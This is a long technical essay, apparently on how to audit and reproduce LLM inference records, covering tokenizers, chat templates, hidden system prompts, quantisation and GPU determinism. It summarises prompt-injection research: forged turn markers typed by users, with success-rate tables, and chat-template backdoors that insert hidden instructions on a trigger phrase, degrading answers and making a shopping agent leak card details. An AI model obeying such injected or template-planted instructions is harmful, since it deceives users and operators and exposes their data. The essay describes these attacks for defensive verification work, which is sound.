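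For years, Hugging Face's Transformers library also had two implementations of many tokenizers, a slow one in Python and a fast one in Rust, which sometimes produced different tokens from the same text. In *use_fast=False tokenizer broken*, a Hugging Face discussion of a different Mistral model, a user encoded ".wizards.NOT.RELEASE.APPLICATION" with both. The fast version produced 4 tokens and the slow one 11, because the slow one used an old splitting pattern. Version 5 of the library consolidates the two into one recommended path, but an auditor of an older output still needs to know which implementation ran.

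### Recording the token numbers

The obvious remedy is to store the token numbers themselves. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return them for both the prompt, after the template has been applied, and the answer. A verifier can then replay the recorded prompt numbers through the model and compare the output numbers without using the tokenizer. Differences between library versions no longer matter, nor does whether a word was split as "H", "AVING" or "HAV", "ING".

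Customers can do this only if the service returns the token numbers. Microsoft notes in its documentation for Agent Lightning, a training framework, that OpenAI's public API doesn't return them.

But a replay that starts from token numbers can't check which words those numbers represent. If someone had used NVIDIA's altered tokenizer on a chat model, the record would contain 3499 and the replay would match exactly, even though the user typed "deny". The benefits office's record would contain 5120 and also match. Because the replay leaves out the tokenizer, it can't detect that the tokenizer was altered, so the verifier has to check it separately.

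That requires the text and the numbers together, plus a tokenizer whose digest matches the publisher's reference value. For the output, the verifier decodes the recorded numbers and compares the result with the text the user saw. This immediately exposes the official's swap, since 5120 decodes to "deny" under the published table. (Control tokens that the engine drops from the visible text need separate treatment.)

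To check the input, the verifier should encode the user's text with the reference tokenizer, at the recorded library version and settings, and require the same token numbers. Decoding is too weak a test because it accepts every split that spells the right text, including one that a prover found by searching. Some vocabularies even have several numbers for one string. In Gemma 2, tokens 330 and 235317 both decode to "q", and Geh and colleagues counted 8,381 pairs of tokens that share a string in that vocabulary and 309,862 in Llama 3's.

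This stricter test can reject records from honest providers. To avoid drift, an agent continuing a conversation might pass back the original token numbers of the model's earlier reply, and these may not be canonical. If the record marks which parts of the prompt came from an earlier output, the verifier can compare them with the numbers recorded for that output. The user's text remains a gap, because a provider that supplies both the text and the numbers can make them agree. The customer therefore needs to keep or sign the original message.

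### User text that becomes a control token

Encoding the whole prompt again does not show who wrote each part. The strings for a model's turn markers are public, and a tokenizer normally converts them to control tokens wherever they appear, including inside a user's message or a document the model retrieves. A user can type the marker that closes the user's turn, then the marker that opens a system turn, then an instruction. The model receives the same control tokens as if the operator had written that system message.

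Two different requests can produce identical token numbers. For example, the numbers can be the same whether the operator told the model to approve an application or the applicant typed that instruction into a form. Both requests replay exactly, so an auditor can't tell from the replay who gave the instruction, and the operator can blame the applicant for it. A log of the flattened prompt has the same ambiguity. The record needs the original list of messages, with each message's role, length and content fixed before the template joins them.

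Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, measured how common the problem is among the 400 most-downloaded text-generation models on a public hub. They excluded 120 that had no chat template and 24 whose tokenizers loaded only by running the repository's own code. In all 256 remaining models, some string in a user's message could become a control token.

The usual advice is to turn on an option (split_special_tokens) that splits these strings like ordinary text. With the option on, 56.6% of the tokenizers were still vulnerable. The option affects only tokens labelled as special in the repository, and in many repositories the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning lack that label. The share still vulnerable was 84.7% for Qwen's tokenizers and 72.2% for DeepSeek's, but zero for those from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

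The paper's defence uses two encoders. One handles ordinary text and has no table of special strings, so nothing a user types can produce a control token. The template's control tokens go in directly as numbers. (Mistral AI's *Demystifying Mistral's Instruct Tokenization & Chat Templates* describes a similar method in the company's library, which converts a request directly to numbers, while Transformers first builds a string.) On prompts without an attack, the defence gave the same token numbers as the standard tokenizer. It would also settle the dispute between the operator and the applicant, because a real marker and a typed one would have different numbers.

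It does much less to stop the model from obeying the injected text. Yang and colleagues tested five models on 296 items of sentiment classification, textual inference and question answering. They hid the same instruction in each item, to reply with a particular code, and varied only what came before it. These are the average success rates when the system message described the task and gave no warning:

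| What introduced the instruction | Standard tokenizer | Nameless tokenization |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Misspelled turn markers | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| A forged user turn | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| A forged system turn | 46.9% | 68.0% |
| A forged tool result (two models) | 33.1% | 7.4% |

Misspelled markers, which never become control tokens, worked almost as well as real ones, so most of the attack's strength came from text that looked like a turn boundary. The large improvement for tool results came almost entirely from one model, Qwen3.8-27B, where the attack's success rate fell from 66.2% to 14.5%.

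The defence raised the average success rate of forged system turns by 21 points. With Llama 3.1 8B, success rose from 25.7% to 90.9%, and with Gemma 4 31B from 8.8% to 51.7%. It fell for two of the five models, though for GPT-OSS 20B only from 100% to 99%. Yang and colleagues note that without the control tokens, the same marker text stays inside the live user turn. In this test, some models followed an instruction there more often than in a separate system turn.

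The control tokens mattered more when the system message also told the model to treat the user's message as data. With that sentence added, a plain injected instruction worked on Llama 3.1 8B only 4.1% of the time, but a forged user turn still worked 98.3% of the time. Nameless tokenization reduced the forged turn's success rate to 50.0% on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 99.0% to 23.3% on Ministral 3 8B.

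## Chat templates and hidden prompt text

An exact replay needs the right tokenizer and every character the model read, which may include text the user never wrote. The chat template adds some of this text, and providers add system prompts, tool definitions and the date. These additions affect the output as directly as the user's own words do.

### A program that runs on every call

The engine runs the chat template again for every request. Most templates are written in Jinja, which has conditions and string operations, so a template can print different text depending on what the user wrote. According to Hugging Face's *Writing a chat template*, a template can also read any extra argument the calling software passes and call a function that returns the current date and time.

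The text that comes out, called the rendered prompt, is therefore

p = T(m, a, d),

where T is the template, m is the list of messages, a stands for the other arguments and d is the date and time. The same template and messages can give different prompts if a or d changes. For example, Qwen3's template has a switch for reasoning. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* shows that when the caller turns the switch off, the template writes an empty reasoning block at the start of the reply.

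The software that runs the template can also matter, because Jinja has implementations in several programming languages. Hugging Face warns that when a template prints a list or dictionary directly, one implementation may put single quotation marks around the entries while another uses double quotation marks. The model then receives different tokens.

An engine can find the template in several places. Older versions of Hugging Face's library save it in tokenizer_config.json, as *Templates for Chat Models* describes, while the current version writes a separate file, chat_template.jinja. A GGUF file stores it as metadata beside the weights. llama.cpp and vLLM also have a launch option that supplies a different template. AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers*, a guide for Amazon's model-hosting service, advises supplying the template in only one place to avoid confusion. It adds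 that one configuration file can hold several named templates, such as one for ordinary chat and one for tool use, so the file's digest doesn't show which one the engine ran.

### Why an uncovered template permits almost any output

Suppose the benefits office records digests of the weights, tokenizer, engine and sampling settings, along with the applicant's message, but not the template. An official changes the stored output from "deny" to "approve" and, before the audit, writes a template whose system turn instructs the model to answer "approve" whatever the application says. When the auditor renders the message with this template and replays it, the model outputs "approve" and every digest matches.

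The official could also write the start of the reply. Hugging Face's library has an option that leaves the last assistant message open for the model to continue, and a template can do the same. If the assistant's turn begins with "The applicant meets every condition, so the decision is to", the model will probably continue with "approve".

How close this comes to "any output" depends on how reliably the model follows instructions. *BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this by using the template to add one sentence to the system turn, telling the model to give a chosen label to any text containing a trigger word. With Llama 3.1 70B, this worked on over 99% of triggered texts in three classification tasks and on 93.9% in a fourth, which had 14 classes. In the fifth, which sorted product reviews into six categories, it worked on only 35.6%, against 16.7% for a clean template.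 Some smaller models barely responded. Phi-3.5-mini gave the chosen label for 47% of triggered film reviews, no better than the 50% expected without the attack.

Wang and colleagues couldn't edit the templates of commercial models, so they put the same sentence in the system prompts of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The success rate was at least 92.5% on every task. They attribute the difference to the commercial models' better instruction following.

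The official in the example has an easier job than these attackers. The template has to work for only one request and needs no trigger, and the official can revise it until it produces the answer the official wants. However, an auditor can read the template. A blunt instruction would stand out in a short file, but templates that support tools can exceed 100 lines.

### A backdoor in a redistributed file

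The same weakness can affect an honest operator who gets a model from a dishonest distributor. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who downloads a legitimate GGUF model, replaces the template inside the file and uploads the result to a public site such as Hugging Face. The attacker does not change the weights and has no access to the training data or the victim's servers.

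The altered template T′ adds a hidden instruction only when the user's message contains a trigger phrase:

T′(m) = prepend(π, T(m)) if mᵤ contains τ, and T′(m) = T(m) otherwise.

Here mᵤ is the latest user message, τ is the trigger and π is the instruction, which goes into the system context ahead of the operator's system prompt. The attacker picks a trigger phrase that the intended victims are likely to type anyway. The change to the template takes fewer than ten lines. Without the trigger, the rendered prompt is identical to the original, so testing the model with ordinary requests does not expose the change.

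Fogel and colleagues tested eighteen models from seven families (Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, Phi, GPT-OSS and Aya Expanse), ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model with the clean and the altered template, with and without the trigger phrase. This separates the effect of the backdoor from any effect of the phrase itself.

One test used 500 factual questions per condition. The trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8%. The wrong answers read like normal ones. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, a clean model answered the priesthood and a triggered one answered medicine. When either the trigger or the altered template was missing, accuracy stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the baseline on average.

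In the other test, the prompts requested references, and the template instructed the model to include a web address chosen by the attacker. The address appeared in 90% of answers when the model was told to include it openly, 81% when it was told to put it in a hidden comment, and 67% when it was told to encode it. The address never appeared in the other three conditions.

Within a family, larger models tended to be easier to control. With the trigger present, the 1-billion-parameter Llama answered 19.2% of questions correctly, and the 70-billion one answered 0.2%. Fogel and colleagues link this to better instruction following but don't claim to have shown the cause. The newer Qwen3 models were harder to control, and the 4-billion version still answered 67.6% of questions correctly.

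The choice of engine gave no protection. On three models run under llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, triggered accuracy was between 2.0% and 9.8% in all twelve combinations. This is expected because the template finishes running before the engine computes anything.

Fogel and colleagues then tested agents, which are models that act through tools. They ran 3,868 episodes on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench (ASB), with these success rates for the attacker's goal:

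| Model | AgentDojo, triggered | ASB, triggered | ASB, altered template without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 60.9% | 83.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 33.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 15.8% | 7.0% |

Without the trigger, the attacker's goal was met in at most 0.8% of AgentDojo episodes. The backdoor does not explain GPT-OSS-20B's higher rate on ASB, because the model chose the attacker's tool in 17.2% of episodes even with a clean template. Qwen3-8B rarely refused the hidden instruction. In about 46% of its AgentDojo failures, it reasoned only about the user's task, and in another 28% it ran out of tokens while reasoning.

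The paper's summary claims that the attack bypassed every defence tested. Three of the four gave Mistral-8B almost no protection, because they look for malicious text in documents or tool results and the template's text arrives as a system instruction. The fourth cut the attack's success rate from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

Two demonstrations used real agent software with fake data. In one, a shopping agent sent the buyer's card details to the researchers' server in all four triggered runs, then completed the purchase normally. In the other, a coding agent added a link to an outside script when the developer asked it to make an application "production ready". These were small trials, but they show that an agent can cause harm that doesn't appear in the text of its answer.

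### What a digest of the file can catch

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered files to Hugging Face, and the site's checks for malware, unsafe loading code and known file-format attacks flagged none of them. Their published evidence is a screenshot for one model, and they removed the files afterwards. A template made of ordinary Jinja statements contains nothing these scanners look for. When told of the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system, and the makers of LM Studio, a program for running models locally, said that users are responsible for the files they download.

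Wang and colleagues got the same result with Hugging Face's scanners. They also asked GPT-4o to judge whether templates were malicious. It raised no false alarms but flagged the altered templates in only 15 of 200 queries. GPT-4o is an old model, so a current one might do better.

A digest can reveal a changed template without anyone having to recognise malicious text, but only if it covers the template. The tool that Fogel and colleagues used to alter GGUF files replaces the template and leaves the weights untouched, so a digest of the weights alone stays the same. A digest of the whole file changes, but detecting the change requires a trusted digest of the original file.

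A verifier often has no independent reference value to check a GGUF file against. According to Fogel and colleagues, model developers typically publish full-precision weights, and other people make the quantised GGUF files that users run. The developer then has no digest for those files. GGUF files on Hugging Face also have no signatures or record of who built them and from what.

The template is easier to check than the rest of the file because quantising a model does not require changing it. A verifier can extract the template and compare it with the one in the developer's repository. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that compares the templates in two GGUF files by SHA-256 digest and line by line.

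They doubt that such comparisons would work for a whole platform, because many organisations change templates for good reasons and every change would trigger an alarm. In their tests, combining a template that marked user text as untrusted with a safety-oriented system prompt raised refusals of malicious requests by about 12 percentage points. They suggest scanning instead for templates that check the user's words and then add system instructions, but they concede that an attacker could disguise this pattern.

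False alarms matter less to an auditor who is checking one disputed output. An operator who uses a custom template can publish its digest beforehand, and the auditor then has only one unfamiliar program to read. Reviewing templates may be manageable even for a platform. As of April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 Hugging Face repositories, but only 3,130 distinct templates. Reviewers could read each template once, approve it by digest, and then check only new ones.

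Fogel (2026) argues in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* that model developers should sign their templates. Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, sells a product that detects altered templates, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. Fogel acknowledges in the same article that nobody knows how common tampered templates are in practice.

A file digest also does not cover a template supplied at launch. The instructions for reproducing the shopping demonstration load the altered template this way, so the GGUF file could be an exact copy of the original.

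### System prompts, tool definitions and dates

Commercial API providers may add text that their customers cannot inspect. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API and got the right answer, though the request contained no date. When he added his own system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the same date in French, so his prompt had not replaced the hidden one.

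Another user got GPT-5 to print what looked like the hidden text. It contained the date, a default level of detail of 3 out of 10, and an unexplained number labelled "Juice". Willison thought the copy was probably accurate but could not confirm it. A model can invent such text, so a leaked copy is poor evidence of what the provider added to a particular request.

In *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a poster writing as OpenAI staff confirmed that the company appends a sentence about the knowledge cutoff to the system message for GPT-4o mini. The poster said the model makes more mistakes about recent events without it. Users in *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06* report that a later model also receives a cutoff and the current date, and they believe the cutoff is wrong.

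Hidden text can override the customer's instructions. *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* describes a developer who told several models to behave as though the date were 6 February 2026, so that a test would give the same result every time. GPT-5.2 did so, but GPT-5 mini gave the date as 12 February and reported high confidence.

Even a date that seems irrelevant to the task may affect the answer. In an informal test in 2023, Lynch gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task 477 times with a date in May and 477 times with one in December. The May answers were about 5% longer on average, a difference too large to attribute to chance. This is one user's result on an old model, but even a much smaller difference would make an exact replay fail.

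A customer who records only their own messages can't rule out that the hidden prompt text caused a bad answer. If nobody records that text, the provider can also deny that its model produced an output when it did.

Tool definitions also become prompt text. If a developer passes a tool to the library as a Python function, the library converts it into a structured description, which the template then turns into text for the model. This text can look quite different from what the developer supplied. Hugging Face gives the example of Command-R, whose template rewrites the descriptions as Python function headers because the model saw tools in that form during training. Changing a tool's description may affect when the model calls it, even if the user's message and the template stay the same. The record should therefore include the definitions that the template received, in their original order.

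Templates that insert the date cause trouble even when nobody hides anything, because the prompt changes daily while the template's digest stays the same. Transformers takes the date from the server's local clock, according to *hf chat template*, the documentation for a separate program that renders these templates. A server in Tokyo and one set to Greenwich time would therefore insert different dates for nine hours a day.

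A verifier can solve this by recording the time and time zone and setting the clock to match during the replay. The same rendering program offers a fixed clock for repeatable tests. If the record omits the date, a dishonest operator can try a year's worth of dates and claim whichever one gives the preferred answer. Most dates would probably make no difference, but one could change a close decision. An outside timestamp on the record limits the operator to one or two dates.

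### Hashing the template or the rendered prompt

A record can hold a digest of the template, the rendered prompt, or both. The table shows which digests change in each case described so far, assuming that the template inserts the date and that the system prompt and tool definitions come from outside the template.

| What changes | Weights only | Whole GGUF file | Template the engine ran | Rendered prompt |
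|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template inside the GGUF file; request has no trigger | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Template inside the GGUF file; request has the trigger | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Template supplied at launch; request has the trigger | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden system prompt or tool definition | No | No | No | Yes |
| Date | No | No | No | Yes |

A publisher can provide a reference value for the template's digest, and one comparison then covers every request that uses the template. But the digest fixes only the template, so the verifier also needs the messages, arguments, date and Jinja version to work out the model's input.

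The digest of the rendered prompt identifies the exact text that reached the tokenizer in a request, so the verifier doesn't have to run the template or know which Jinja software the operator used. However, no publisher can supply a reference digest for a prompt that contains a user's message. If an altered template inserts a hidden instruction, the operator's software will hash it with the rest of the prompt, and the replay will match. The prompt also doesn't show who wrote each part of it, which matters if a user can type control tokens.

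If the record keeps the full prompt's text as well as its digest, someone who reads it can still spot the instruction, whereas a triggered backdoor leaves no trace in a log of the original messages.

With both digests and the inputs, the verifier can compare the template with the publisher's reference value, run it on the recorded messages, arguments and date, and confirm that the result matches the recorded prompt digest. An added instruction must then come from the template, where the comparison exposes it, or from a recorded input, where the verifier can see it.

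### Committing to a secret prompt

Providers may want to keep a system prompt secret, for instance because it contains safety rules that users might try to evade. They can still fix its content in advance by publishing a digest. A plain digest would leak some information, since anyone with a suspected copy of the prompt could hash it and see whether it matches. The provider can prevent this by hashing the prompt together with a long random number:

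C = H(r, s),

where s is the secret prompt, r is the random number and H is a hash function, applied with the length of each field written first. C reveals nothing useful about s to someone who doesn't know r. The provider also can't later find a different prompt that gives the same C.

The provider publishes C before using the hidden prompt and includes it in the record of every response. In a dispute, the provider gives r and s to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor recomputes C, adds the customer's messages, renders the full prompt and replays the request. The customer learns the result without seeing the hidden prompt.

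If the provider publishes commitments to several prompts, it has to state with each response which one applies, so that it can't choose one after a complaint. If s includes today's date, C changes every day, so the provider should commit to the text with a blank for the date and record the date openly.

A provider can also reveal only part of the prompt by putting each paragraph, along with its own random number, in a Merkle tree. For example, it could then show a customer the paragraph about refunds while keeping its safety rules private.

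The commitment alone doesn't show that the engine used s. An auditor with the weights can test this by replay, and some cryptographic proofs can bind a prompt to an output without revealing the prompt. The commitment also has to cover all the text the provider adds. If it covers only the system prompt, the provider can put another instruction in the template or a tool definition.

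## Weights, engine builds and hardware: what fixes the numbers

A record of the rendered prompt and its token IDs doesn't specify how the engine does the arithmetic. Two engines can produce different answers from the same weights and tokens because GPU arithmetic involves rounding, and different software rounds at different points.

### How the order of addition can change an answer

GPUs often store a model's numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 16 and 32, BF16 can represent only multiples of 0.125, so any sum in that range must round to one of them.

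Suppose the benefits office's model computes the score for "approve" by adding 0.0625 to 16 four times. The first addition gives 16.0625, exactly halfway between 16 and 16.125, and the standard rule for ties rounds it down to 16. The other three additions do the same. If the engine adds the four small numbers first, nothing gets lost:

(((16 + 0.0625) + 0.0625) + 0.0625) + 0.0625 = 16

16 + (0.0625 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 + 0.0625) = 16.25

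If "deny" scores 16.125, greedy decoding outputs "deny" with the first order and "approve" with the second.

Inference engines usually add in a 32-bit format and round to 16 bits when they store a result, so each error is much smaller than if they added in 16 bits. But a model does billions of additions per token, and a GPU splits long sums among many threads. How it splits them depends on the kernel, the compiled routine for one operation, such as multiplying two matrices.

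Rounding changes a token only when the two leading candidates are nearly tied. But long answers contain many near ties, and after the first changed token the model is continuing a different text. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by Yuan and colleagues in which reasoning models running in BF16 on different set-ups diverged on essentially every problem within about the first 100 tokens. Where they diverged, the probabilities of the top two tokens differed by a fraction of a percent.

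*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) ran Qwen3-8B under 12 combinations of batch size (how many requests the engine processes together) and number of GPUs. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the 12 combinations produced an average of 12.00 different outputs per problem, so no two gave the same output for the same problem.

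### Weights in the form the engine uses

A digest of the published 16-bit weights doesn't determine the calculation if the engine runs a quantised copy. Some quantisation methods choose the rounding scale by running sample inputs through the model, a step called calibration.

The choice of calibration samples affects the quantized model's outputs. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) applied the same 8-bit recipe twice to each of several small models, using two separate sets of 256 calibration inputs. The two builds of one image classifier disagreed on 3.44% of inputs, and those of another on 4.16%, about as often as either build disagreed with the original. The same problem arises wherever calibration sets the scale, though these were not language models. "The 8-bit version" of a model can therefore refer to many different sets of numbers.

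The nominal bit width is also a poor guide to the precision of the intermediate values. Lim and Yong first kept the values passed between layers at 12 bits, and their small test model produced nonsense. When they kept those values at about 24 bits, with the nominal setting still at 12, next-token agreement with the unquantised model rose from 16% to about 90%. Ten registrations with the same calibration seed produced identical fingerprints, so the quantisation itself was repeatable.

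The record should contain a digest of the quantised file that the engine loads, including its scales. If the engine quantises 16-bit weights while loading them, no such file exists, so the record needs a digest of the 16-bit weights plus the exact quantisation software and settings.

### When a GPU repeats itself exactly

Cankaya (2026) argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that, once the weights are fixed, a verifier usually doesn't need to tolerate small differences between runs. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, and has in mind an agreement between rival nations to restrain AI development. Under such an agreement, a cheating developer could use a tolerance for rounding to hide modified software, unreported requests or messages encoded in the outputs.

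Cankaya ran unmodified vLLM and Transformers on rented NVIDIA GPUs without turning on any settings for repeatable results. The models included Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM, in formats from 16 bits down to 4, and most prompts were around 10,000 tokens long. Cankaya compared token probabilities and, where possible, the values inside the model. When comparing generation under different conditions, Cankaya fed both runs the same tokens so that an early difference could not make the texts diverge.

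| What changed between runs | Effect on the numbers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | None, except with some integer-quantised models |
| One physical card for another of the same product | None |
| Whole layers spread over 1, 2 or 4 GPUs | None |
| A100 for H100 | Different |
| CUDA 12.8 for 12.9, on A100 | None |
| CUDA 11.8 for 12.1, on A100 | 1–5% difference inside the model |
| Number of requests in the batch | Usually different, but often none with long prompts |
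| Text of the other requests in the batch | None |

Cankaya traced the exceptions in the first row to atomic addition, in which many GPU threads add their partial sums to the same memory cell as they finish. The finishing order depends on conditions such as memory traffic and clock speed, so the sum can change from run to run. Qwen3-8B gave identical results every time in the 4-bit format AWQ, and also in GPTQ, another 4-bit format, when vLLM used its Marlin kernel. With Marlin turned off, vLLM ran the GPTQ model with a kernel that contains atomic additions, and repeated runs diverged. Cankaya found no other true nondeterminism. All the other differences came from a change in conditions and were repeatable.

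Batch size matters because it changes the shape of the matrices, and that shape affects which kernel the library picks and how the kernel divides the sums. With prompts above about 4,000 tokens, batch size stopped affecting the numbers computed while the model processed the prompt. During generation, neighbouring batch sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave identical results, though less often as the text grew.

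Since the text of the other requests had no effect, an operator can record the batch without keeping other customers' messages. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) identifies a possible exception in some mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. If each part accepts only a limited number of tokens, other requests can affect which part handles a given token.

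CUDA is NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs. Cankaya attributes the difference between versions 11.8 and 12.1 (given as 12.0 in a footnote) to changes in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic. These changes altered the available kernels and the rules for choosing among them. The update from 12.8 to 12.9 made no such changes for the A100.

In a separate test of seven GPU products, ten runs on each product gave identical results. The H100's results also matched those of the newer H200. The A100 and A40 gave different results from each other, even though both belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation, so a record should name the product as well as the generation.

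Lim and Yong found that repeating an inference didn't always reproduce the same tokens. In each of ten runs on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, they repeated an inference twice, and 16 of the 20 repeats matched the first attempt. They attribute the variation to the order of floating-point operations but haven't identified the kernel responsible. Their result is compatible with Cankaya's conclusion, which covers only vLLM and Transformers, because they used their own modified engine.

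Faulty hardware can also cause variation. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026), a company's account of its own inference service, reports that defective memory made outputs vary during testing until the company turned on error correction. An auditor should therefore run a replay several times. If the replays differ, a mismatch with the record is weak evidence of forgery.

### Reproducing the GPU's rounding on a CPU

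Cankaya also wrote an emulator that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts a GPU's results. It copies the order in which each kernel adds numbers and the way the GPU's matrix units discard low-order bits. GPUs approximate functions such as exponentials, so Cankaya recorded the hardware's outputs in advance, in one case storing the output for every possible 32-bit input in a 4-gigabyte table.

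The emulator matched the GPU on all 71 million values compared in a test of one attention block of Qwen3-4B with a 4,000-token input. It also matched four GPU products on feed-forward blocks, the other main part of each layer. Most tests covered single blocks, but the emulator also matched an A100 running the complete model on inputs of 32 and 250 tokens.

The emulator failed on the H100 with a 100-token input, getting 37.9% of the values in one step wrong. The errors disappeared at 250 tokens. For some short inputs on that chip, cuBLAS picks a kernel from a proprietary family that Cankaya hasn't modelled. The emulator also doesn't yet cover the mixture-of-experts architecture, which most frontier models use.

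### Five items, and what they leave out

From these experiments, Cankaya derives five things to record when the engine uses no floating-point atomic additions:

1. the GPU product;
2. the exact weights, in the quantised format used;
3. how the GPUs share the model, separately for reading the prompt and for generating;
4. the software versions and any custom kernels;
5. the batch size at each forward pass.

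The last item is one number per generated token. If the engine mixes requests whose prompts it is still processing with requests for which it is already generating tokens, the record must also include the state and length of each request. The operator can add a digest of an internal value from late in the calculation, such as the last layer's result for the last token, which depends on most of the calculation before it.

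The list fixes the tensors, the arrays of numbers the model computes. A footnote excludes sampling settings such as temperature, and the list doesn't mention the tokenizer or the chat template. The list suits Cankaya's purpose, which is to check what the chips computed, but it doesn't identify the text the user typed or saw. Even with all five items fixed, an official could swap "approve" and "deny" in the tokenizer's table or add an instruction through the template, and a replay with the altered file would match every bit of the original computation.

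An unrecorded template can also make reliable hardware look unreliable. Cooper and colleagues compared a Llama 3.2 model on several GPU types, and some of their runs continued past midnight. The template then inserted a new date, and up to 37.6% of prompts diverged between GPUs in comparisons that otherwise showed no divergence. The researchers fixed the date for all their reported experiments.

### Why two builds of one engine differ

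"Software versions" is the hardest of the five items to specify, because a version number doesn't determine the machine code that runs. The engine build includes compiled kernels and choices the software makes on the operator's machine.

One of those choices is autotuning, in which software times several kernels on the local GPU and keeps the fastest. When two are almost equally fast, random timing noise can decide between them. TensorRT, NVIDIA's tool for turning a model into an optimised engine, autotunes this way. NVIDIA's *Precision Control* says that separate builds will typically not give bit-identical results. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Is TensorRT inference deterministic/reproducibile?* says that a single built engine should repeat its results, but a rebuilt engine may produce different ones.

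Cooper and colleagues ran the same autotuning search for nine matrix shapes on an A100, an L40S and an H100. The search selected the same configuration on all three GPUs for only three shapes. Repeating it on one GPU changed the selected configuration for one of the nine.

*Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) reports that recompiling AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts protein structures, for the same type of GPU changed the top-ranked structure in 7.3% of predictions. With autotuning turned off, all 300 recompiled predictions were bit-identical, and the run took 1% longer. An operator can't apply this fix after the fact, because turning autotuning off changed the top-ranked structure in 12.0% of predictions compared with the tuned version.

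Some engines tune or compile kernels only when they start, so a digest taken at installation doesn't cover those kernels. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes work by Schlögl and colleagues, who found that a network's outputs varied because of timing tests run just before inference.

A container packages a program with its libraries so that it can run on different machines, but it uses the host's GPU driver. The digest of a container image therefore doesn't cover the driver, which may translate kernels into the final machine code.

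A setting may also apply to only part of the engine. NVIDIA GPUs can speed up 32-bit multiplication by shortening the inputs to the TF32 format. Cooper and colleagues warn that turning TF32 off in PyTorch has no effect on kernels written in Triton, a language for GPU programs. TensorRT allows TF32 by default, and *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* found that using it changed an image classifier's decision on 9 of 7,854 images.

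An engine build can stop representing its weights without reporting an error. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a system that put new weights into an existing TensorRT engine after each block of training. TensorRT reported success, but the engine no longer reproduced the network's predictions because it relied on an optimisation that was invalid for the new weights. Repeating the operation with identical inputs changed individual scores by 10 to 15 points, even though a digest of the new weights would have matched each time.

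### An engine that ignores the model

Someone can also change the engine on purpose. Suppose the official at the benefits office adds a rule that returns "approve" whenever a request contains one applicant's reference number. The engine still loads and runs the published weights, then discards the result for that request. The digests of the weights, tokenizer, template and sampling settings all still match.

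An auditor who replays the request on the office's engine will get "approve" every time. If the record doesn't cover the engine build, the acceptance set contains every possible output, because the official can add a rule to the engine that produces any of them.

Getting the same output from a repeated run doesn't show that the engine used the model. Qin and colleagues give the extreme example of an engine that never uses the model at all. It assigns every token a score of zero and always outputs token 0, so it is perfectly deterministic.

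The official may not need to write a rule. If the model was nearly undecided between answers, the official can rebuild an autotuned engine until it gives the preferred one. Each build is genuine, so an auditor who reads the code will find nothing wrong. This gives much less control than editing the engine, since the official can only choose among answers the model almost gave. An operator can also use this method to repudiate an output, by presenting a different genuine build that gives a different text.

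### Source digests, binary digests and reproducible builds

To expose the added rule, the auditor needs a reference value for the engine. A digest of the source code identifies what the programmers wrote, which the auditor can read, while a digest of the binary identifies the machine code compiled from it, which the machine runs. If the record contains only the source digest, the official can publish clean code and run something else. A binary digest alone tells the auditor which file to run, but the auditor can't easily tell what that file does.

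A reproducible build connects a binary to its source code. The publisher fixes the compiler, its settings and details such as timestamps and file order, so that anyone who compiles the source gets the same binary, bit for bit. Several independent parties can then compile the source and publish the digest of the binary they get. The auditor no longer has to trust the operator's claim that the binary came from the source, but someone still has to read the source to check what it does.

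An auditor can't rebuild cuBLAS because NVIDIA doesn't publish its source, but can compare the operator's file with NVIDIA's release. Autotuning also breaks reproducibility unless the build records its choices. TensorRT has an editable timing cache that stores the kernel selected for each layer, so a later build can select the same one. For kernels compiled at start-up, the operator can keep the compiled files and record their digests.

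A custom engine poses a different problem, because the provider under scrutiny may be its only publisher. The provider can commit to the engine's build in advance, as with a secret prompt, and let an auditor inspect the source in confidence for rules like the official's.

### Pinning the whole environment

EigenAI, by Alves and colleagues, describes what a service must fix for every honest replay to match. Each request specifies the container's digest, the GPU architecture, the driver version, the decoding rule and the seed. Operators and verifiers must use identical GPU products, disable autotuning and turn on error-correcting memory.

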